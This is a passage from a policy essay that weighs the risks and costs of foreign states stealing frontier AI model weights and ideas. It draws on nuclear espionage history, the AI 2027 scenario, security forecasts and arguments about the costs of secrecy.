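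A later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe complicates this. A competitor that is far behind may neglect safety because it sees no other way to win, and a theft that brought it closer could make it more careful. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the same model on the particular dangers of closely matched competitors. The effect of narrowing a lead therefore depends on which of the model's cases real AI developers resemble, which is unknown.

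In both models, hostility increases the danger. According to the report, the exposure of Alan Nunn May's spying in 1946 may have reduced the chance of international control of nuclear weapons. But a theft makes the victim more hostile only if the victim finds out. An undetected theft would narrow the lead without increasing hostility, and could even reduce the danger in some versions of the later model.

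A reader of the report also objected that a leader can slow down to work on safety only if it knows it is ahead, and that without spying it might have to assume its rivals were level with it. The reader added that such models leave out sabotage and war.

### Ord's argument about lead time

Ord warns against treating the history of the bomb as a map, comparing it instead to "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land". His most specific lesson for AI is that developers should work on safety all along, rather than build more powerful systems first and leave safety until just before those systems reach general intelligence, as some people want. Even with security as good as that at Los Alamos, he argues, key ideas would leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would then be only just behind, so a leader who had put off safety work would have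 almost no time for it.

The evidence for the leaks is good. For example, British scientists wrote a report on their atomic bomb work in July 1941, and Moscow had a summary of it by September.

The Soviet Union had the implosion bomb design for about four years before it had enough plutonium to use it, so the leaked idea did not put it just behind the United States. Stolen weights would put a rival with enough chips close behind much sooner, so Ord's argument is stronger for weights than for the kind of secret in his historical account.

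Ord acknowledges that Soviet spying may have succeeded for reasons that won't recur, such as the appeal of communism to Western intellectuals, but he still guesses that spying will remain highly effective. The 2021 report suggests that future AI spies might be motivated by nationalism, a belief in open-source software or money. These motives are plausible, but neither work shows how common such spies would be. Ord's advice doesn't depend heavily on how common they are, because early safety research would be useful even if nothing leaked.

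### Could the United States prevent a theft?

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), by Tschirhart and Stockton, considers how a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could protect its AI. It concludes that the project would need better security than AI research has ever had, for these reasons:

- Anyone with unrestricted access to the weights could easily copy them.
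- The most capable attackers have 1,000 or more specialists, who can spend years combining hacking with recruiting staff and tampering with equipment.
- Insiders are the likeliest source of leaks.
- Nobody has a reliable way to stop attackers from extracting information from a model connected to the internet.

The Manhattan Project's failure to catch any spy at Los Alamos supports the point about insiders.

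The article describes distillation as partly reconstructing a model's weights, but distillation only imitates a model's answers. Researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries, which is better evidence that attackers could recover weights.

The article's estimate of the burden also needs qualifying. Its editors corrected it to say that a project would need the highest of RAND's five security levels only if it had to withstand a top-priority operation by a nation-state. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told the magazine that most staff would not need to read the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Nevo's point partly answers policy researcher Dean Ball's objection that top engineers would join a startup rather than live in rural North Dakota.

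Reducing the number of people with access helps, but a small group can still include a spy. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, assumes that about 0.5 percent of American AI staff with access to important secrets are leaking them to a rival, rising to 1 percent in 2026. He bases the lower figure roughly on the number of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important employees. If each of n people independently has a probability p of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

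| People with access | If 0.5% are spies | If 1% are spies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |

A company would probably do better than this with its last 100 people, since it would choose them partly for their reliability. A spy among them could also take ideas much more easily than weights. Dean compares stealing one kilobyte of secrets a month with stealing two terabytes of weights. The weights are about two billion times as much data, though he puts the difference at about a millionfold.

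### The theft in AI 2027

Dean wrote his forecast as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In the scenario, China's leading developer is about six months behind its American rival, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of an unreleased American model called Agent-2. The Americans notice the theft and retaliate with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

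The stolen model is valuable because it speeds up AI research. Agent-2 triples the speed of its owner's progress on algorithms. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing. If the two halves simply add up, the owner's overall rate of progress doubles (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). In six months the owner would make a year's worth of ordinary progress, and a rival without such a model would fall another six months' worth behind. Stealing Agent-2 could prevent much of this gap, although a thief with fewer chips would get a smaller boost.

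In the same scenario, Russian spies routinely steal algorithms from American companies, but Russia gains little because it has no major AI project, much as Libya gained little from Khan's centrifuges.

None of this is evidence that such a theft will happen or of what it would achieve. The scenario's security forecasts draw partly on anonymous polls at workshops. The scenario calls accurate prediction "an impossible task" and says AI could improve up to about five times faster or slower in 2027 than it describes. It is more useful for showing that a theft could matter much more if AI greatly speeds up research.

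### The case against the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and summarised the objections to doing so. One objection, for which she cites Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) among others, is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Other objections are that private companies lead AI development, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about AI's dangers. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

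For theft, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how easily the technology spreads. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights. The Soviet wait for plutonium is therefore almost useless for estimating how long a thief would need to start using stolen weights.

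Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ. It can supply concepts, show which past mistakes to avoid and make ambitious policies easier to discuss. Discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson. This is a good reason to study nuclear history when thinking about policy, but it gives little support for using that history to estimate how much a theft would speed up a rival, because the differences between the technologies directly affect the estimate. East German industry and the copies of IBM's computers are probably better guides to the economic effects, since AI, like computing, has many civilian uses.

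### Thefts that nobody detected

All these arguments rely on the cases that became public, which may not be typical. Suppose states carry out 100 thefts, 20 of which bring large gains. If investigators discover half of those 20 but only a tenth of the other 80, they will know of 18 thefts, of which 10, or 56 percent, brought large gains. If they instead discover a tenth of the 20 and half of the 80, they will know of 42 thefts, of which only 2, or 5 percent, brought large gains.

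The known cases could overstate or understate how much states gain from stolen technology. A rival's new aircraft may prompt investigators to look for a theft, while stolen files that nobody uses leave little trace. On the other hand, the states that are best at using stolen technology may also be the best at hiding thefts, and clumsy thieves are easier to catch. Victims may also keep quiet about a theft they have discovered, as American officials did while they fed altered products to the KGB.

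Even the record of atomic espionage has gaps. Ord credits the spy "Perseus" with passing on 237 summaries of research papers in 1943, but Klehr and Haynes considered Perseus an invention. If they are right, someone else may have supplied the summaries. Dean's 0.5 percent also counts only known spies, so the true rate at the Manhattan Project may have been higher.

The Stasi's database and the papers Vetrov gave the French suffer less from this problem, because they recorded what spies collected whether or not the victims noticed. But these records became available only because East Germany collapsed and Vetrov changed sides. Historians have no comparable records from most intelligence services that still exist, including those most likely to target AI companies.

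### The costs of secrecy and suspicion

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes a passage from a 2021 book in which Wellerstein warned other scientific fields about secrecy: "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast". He thought secrecy might be justified for information that others were unlikely to discover independently, that could do much more harm than good, and that people could effectively control.

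Weights come closer to meeting these conditions than ideas do. A rival may train an equally good model, but it will not produce the same file by chance. Ideas often occur to several people at once. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible.

Secrecy can also give information away. According to Ord, the Soviets inferred in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb because prominent physicists had stopped publishing. The first release of the Smyth Report included a sentence on reactor poisoning, the build-up of by-products that can stop a reactor. The Americans removed that sentence from the second release, and the Soviets compared the two versions and learned that the problem was important.

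Secrecy could make it harder for outside researchers to find dangerous behaviour in AI models. Hatz also cites Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's argument that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust countries need to cooperate. These problems apply more to hiding research than to guarding weights, since a developer can protect its weights and still publish what it learns about safety.

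Suspicion of staff can also make it harder to hire researchers. AI Frontiers warns that a government project might be unable to complete background checks on many of the people it wanted to hire, because by one measure nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. Even an accurate check would wrongly reject many people. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 applicants are spies, and that a check catches 4 of them but also flags 5 percent of the honest applicants. It would flag about 54 people, 50 of them honest. The 2021 report raises the concern that careful developers would lose such people to less careful competitors.

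A country that treats foreign-born AI researchers as suspected spies might lose them to the country it was worried about. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations that he was a spy. He went on to build missile systems for China, using skills and judgement that a spy could not have copied from a file. The Soviet Union also gave China rockets and technical help in the 1950s, so nobody can say how much later Chinese missiles would have arrived without him. The United States later treated Wen Ho Lee harshly too, holding him in solitary confinement for months on suspicion of helping China.
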